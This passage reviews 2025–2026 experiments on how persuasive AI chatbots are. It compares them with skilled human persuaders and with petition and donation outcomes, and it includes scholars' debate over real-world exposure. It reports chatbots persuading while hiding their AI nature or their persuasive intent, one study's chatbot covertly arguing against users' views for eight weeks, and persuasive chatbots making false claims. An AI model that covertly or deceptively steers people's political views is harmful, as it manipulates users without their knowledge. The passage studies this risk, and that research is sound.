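The strongest contrary evidence comes from Chen, Kalla and Le's own experiments at Yale, with 19,145 participants and seven models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. They compared the fact-based prompt from the *Science* paper with a plain instruction to persuade on two American issues, the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. Their main measure was the share of people taking the chatbot's side, so their effect sizes can't be compared directly with shifts on a 0–100 scale.

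Overall, the fact-based prompt brought no advantage. In the second experiment, in November 2025, it reduced GPT-5's persuasive effect from 20 to 11 percentage points, and GPT-4.1 had shown a smaller drop in the first. The evidence that the prompt made OpenAI's models less persuasive is stronger than the evidence that it helped Claude and Grok, whose slight gains in both experiments were well within the margin of error.

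Chen and colleagues also had an AI model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive techniques. Urging people to take action had the strongest association with opinion change, while using sources and numbers had almost none. But the researchers acknowledge that the chatbots may have urged action mainly when people were already changing their minds. The ratings also measure how prominent evidence was, not how many claims the chatbots made.

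On other points the benchmark fits Tappin's results. General ability was again a poor guide to persuasiveness. Grok 4 had some of the best scores of its time on a hard test of expert knowledge, but it was the least persuasive model overall in both experiments. All four models in the first experiment were also more persuasive than a human campaign video on the immigration question, with an average effect of 20 pp compared with 13.5 pp for the video.

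Taking facts away has weakened AI persuasion in every test described here, but asking for more facts has strengthened it only with some models. Both results would make sense if the first few good facts produce most of the effect and newer models supply them without being asked. The choice of issues may also matter, because most Americans have heard the main arguments about the minimum wage, while many of the 707 British positions were probably less familiar. An experiment that randomly varied only the number of claims in a conversation could settle the question.

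## Does AI out-persuade people, and will that matter outside experiments?

### The contest with skilled people

Most of the experiments so far compared AI with no persuasion at all. A campaign or charity that already employs persuaders needs to know whether AI would do better than them. A 2025 study led by Philipp Schoenegger, with Tappin among its 40 authors, found language models more persuasive than online workers competing for a bonus, though few such workers are experts.

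The 2026 contest was a harder test. Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments in which persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people in 18,978 text conversations. Three of them measured opinions on ten British policy questions. A website randomly matched each participant with a human or an AI persuader, without revealing which. Participants rated the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. The AI models used the fact-heavy prompt that had worked best in the *Science* study.

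Four groups of people competed against them. The first were ordinary online workers, and the second were top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The third were competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The fourth were canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. All but the ordinary workers competed for a top prize of £1,000. The debaters also chose the ten policies, and the team paid them for about eight hours of research.

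| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 pp | 8.2 pp |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 pp | 5.9 pp |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 pp | 5.6 pp |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 pp | 4.6 pp |

Even the most persuasive person in the first two experiments, a debater, had an estimated effect 4 points below AI's average. Among participants who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to people.

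The team then tried to help the humans. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 of the debaters used a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person, and read what the AI would have written in their place. Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1 pp, which was within the margin of error. Measured against the AI models in the same experiment, the gap shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 pp. (The 4.6 in the table uses AI's average over three experiments.)

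Making the AI's replies shorter and slower worked better. The debaters' replies had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI's had averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. When AI models had to write about as little as the debaters and take about as long, their estimated lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 percentage points, with a margin of about 1.7 points either way.

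The AI was therefore no more persuasive per message than a well-prepared debater, and its advantage came from saying more. The slowed models made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This is better evidence for the role of information than the *Science* study offered, because the team assigned the speed limit at random. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the claims, because the limit changed length, delay and content together. Participants who talked to the slower AI also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less.

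Participants were barely more likely to think their partner had lied when a larger share of the partner's claims were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05).

A chatbot's speed would be an advantage in a campaign too, but the experiment's rules also held the humans back. The team disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of their messages, and stopped them from typing while they waited for a reply. A campaign worker could send prepared answers. Canvassers also couldn't use their voices or faces, and nobody was talking to a friend or a family doctor. The team acknowledges that people who already have their audience's trust might do better.

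### Donations, and what was left months later

The fourth experiment used real money. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The team chose that charity to give the 18 canvassers the best chance, because their firm, AppcoUK, had raised £824,297 for it between 2016 and 2023. Compared with the control group, canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people gave after talking to the AI, but the larger difference was in how much each donor gave.

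In September 2026 the team followed up with the participants. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 rated the policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 percentage points. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither AI nor canvassers had a detectable effect on a second decision about four and a half months later.

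The authors argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain as inattention or as participants telling researchers what they wanted to hear. That is a good reason to believe the two points that remained were real. The other eleven points may have been real changes of mind that faded, or they may have partly reflected politeness, and the follow-up can't show which.

### From opinions to actions

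Most of Tappin's research, including his work on AI, measures the opinions people report. In April 2026 he, Hackenburg and colleagues reported two experiments, with 14,779 British adults, that measured what people do. Participants talked with an AI model for about seven minutes about a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty or the treatment of pigs, while a control group discussed something neutral, such as recycling.

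The researchers then asked whether participants wanted to sign. Those who did could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition, and click to sign. The researchers counted only people who completed every step. The signatures went to the real petition.

The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, which used different prompts and some newer models. They also raised the average donation to the organisation by about 8 pence in the first experiment.

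The versions of the AI that moved opinion most did not reliably win the most signatures. This result was less expected, because the two effects should rise together if changing minds leads to action. In the first experiment, which had 15 combinations of model and prompt, the correlation between the effects was 0.05. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Neither correlation was statistically significant.

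Information seems to be part of the reason. In the second experiment, giving people facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, raising the signing rate by 16.2 percentage points. Asking people to plan when and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and letting the model combine all the strategies raised it by 23.7. Where participants said they had learned more, opinions had shifted more, but signing rates had not risen more.

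A campaign that used opinion surveys to choose among these eight strategies could easily have picked the one that won the fewest signatures. Tappin's earlier *Science* study ranked prompts, training methods and models by how far they moved answers on a scale, so that ranking also may not hold for votes or donations. The authors themselves warn that studies of attitudes alone risk "substantially mischaracterizing" AI's influence on behaviour.

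The near-zero correlation is fairly weak evidence against a link. With only 15 points, a correlation of 0.05 has a margin of error from roughly −0.5 to +0.5, so the analysis could easily have missed a moderate link. The comparison of strategies is more convincing because the team preregistered its test of information in the second experiment.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Political scientists call changing people's opinions persuasion and getting supporters to act mobilisation. A chatbot that mobilises sympathisers could affect an election without changing anybody's mind, and an opinion survey would not detect that effect.

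These results also don't fully explain why AI beat the canvassers in the donation contest. If AI beats debaters by supplying more information, but information about an issue does little to make people act, something else may have helped it here. The team had told Claude to explain what a donation would achieve, which is a different kind of information. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven mechanisms the team asked about, from emotion to planning, so their ratings don't show which one was responsible.

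### What Tappin has said

Tappin's public statements are more cautious than some of his papers. In his LSE interview of 13 February 2025, he said that a big question for persuasion research was "how persuasive could advanced AI models become?" He said many people feared that AI would become superhumanly persuasive, which could give whoever controlled the best models a large political advantage. This could add to the influence of wealth, help those in power stay there, or assist foreign interference. He presented this as a possibility to investigate and thought a full answer was some way off.

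When LSE announced the *Science* paper on 9 December 2025, Tappin said that policymakers and the public should be "clear-eyed about both its potential and its limitations". The announcement also included stronger warnings from the paper, in which he and his co-authors wrote that post-training for persuasion could further concentrate the power of those with privileged access to it, and that groups with little computing power could use it to get around the safeguards on commercial models. Co-author Helen Margetts called the study "path-breaking".

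That month he also argued in an essay, *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, that a message's total effect depends on how many people see it as well as how much it persuades each of them. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. In a hypothetical example, an advert that wins over 1% of a million viewers gains 10,000 supporters, while a chatbot that wins over 10% of 10,000 users gains 1,000.

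By mid-2026 Tappin was calling concern about political mass persuasion by chatbots "rather overblown". He gave two reasons in *Are AI Chatbots Harmful or Beneficial?* First, most people are busy and not very interested in politics, so those willing to discuss it with a chatbot for five or ten minutes may be a fraction of those who would watch a 30-second advert. Second, chatbots should be compared with whatever they replace. Chatbots told to persuade make false claims, but political adverts are also full of spin. He also did not think it was obviously harmful to change votes with accurate information and reasonable arguments.

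He made the same point about the law. The European Union's AI Act prohibits manipulative systems that harm people by causing "a decision that they would not have otherwise taken", but he found no definition of "otherwise" in the Act or its guidelines. It could mean using no AI, using a different AI or talking to a friend, and each comparison might lead to a different verdict.

The two positions are compatible. In 2025 he was asking how persuasive a model could become once somebody was listening, and in 2026 how many people would listen. His experiments provide much of the answer to the first question, at least for text, but little evidence on the second, because participants are paid to take part.

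### Where is the persuasion?

Simon (2026) reached a similar view that autumn in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*. He accepts the experimental results but argues that getting people's attention is harder than persuading them. He also cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that weakens the strongest version of this argument. Even after counting the cost of reaching people, they put AI persuasion at $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. If they are right, AI still has a modest advantage despite the difficulty of getting attention.

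Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, goes further and argues that AI's persuasive success in experiments has not carried over to the world outside them. His evidence varies in quality. In the 2026 American midterm elections, campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it from Republicans, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This shows little about chatbots, because an AI-generated advert is not a conversation and polls miss for many reasons. Effects as small as those Tappin and Hewitt found for ordinary campaign adverts would also be too small to detect in such a result.

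Tadepalli also points to OpenAI's first report on covert foreign influence operations that used its models. None of the five operations gained much of an audience. But the report dates from 2024, before most of the models in Tappin's conversation experiments existed.

His figures on text messages are more useful because they measure attention directly. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of campaigns use chatbots that can hold thousands of text conversations with voters in a day. In one campaign, according to Tadepalli, 1.7% of the targeted voters replied, and 10% to 20% of those stayed in the conversation for an hour or more. For every 10,000 voters targeted, 170 replied and 17 to 34 stayed, so if the chatbot won over one in ten of those who replied, it would gain 17 supporters.

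The researchers had already conceded much of this. In the contest paper, Hackenburg and colleagues write that 14-minute conversations are hard to reproduce outside a paid survey, that people who would not volunteer for them may respond differently, and that exposure may matter more than persuasiveness. The petition study has a similar caveat. Both studies also withheld information that real voters might know or guess. The contest did not tell people whether they were talking to an AI, and the petition study told its models not to reveal that they were trying to persuade. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing the intent to persuade made the AI less persuasive on all 60 British policy issues tested.

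The most direct test so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026), a field experiment by Joshua Kalla, one of the researchers behind the Yale benchmark. Kalla gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single openly persuasive conversation. The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the single open conversation.

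Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. The result also confirms that such conversations are very effective when people have them, which supports Tappin's distinction between persuasiveness and exposure.

That distinction doesn't always support the sceptics' case. A campaign has to win attention for its chatbot, but the companies that make the most popular chatbots already have it. In the contest paper, Hackenburg and colleagues note that hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose chatbots each week, including for politics, and that suppliers could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. By the arithmetic in Tappin's essay, a shift of 1 percentage point among 50 million users would be 500,000 people, far more than any texting campaign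 is likely to win over. Kalla's estimate is a weak basis for that forecast because it covers a single policy and, with roughly a thousand people in each group, an effect that small is hard to distinguish from zero.
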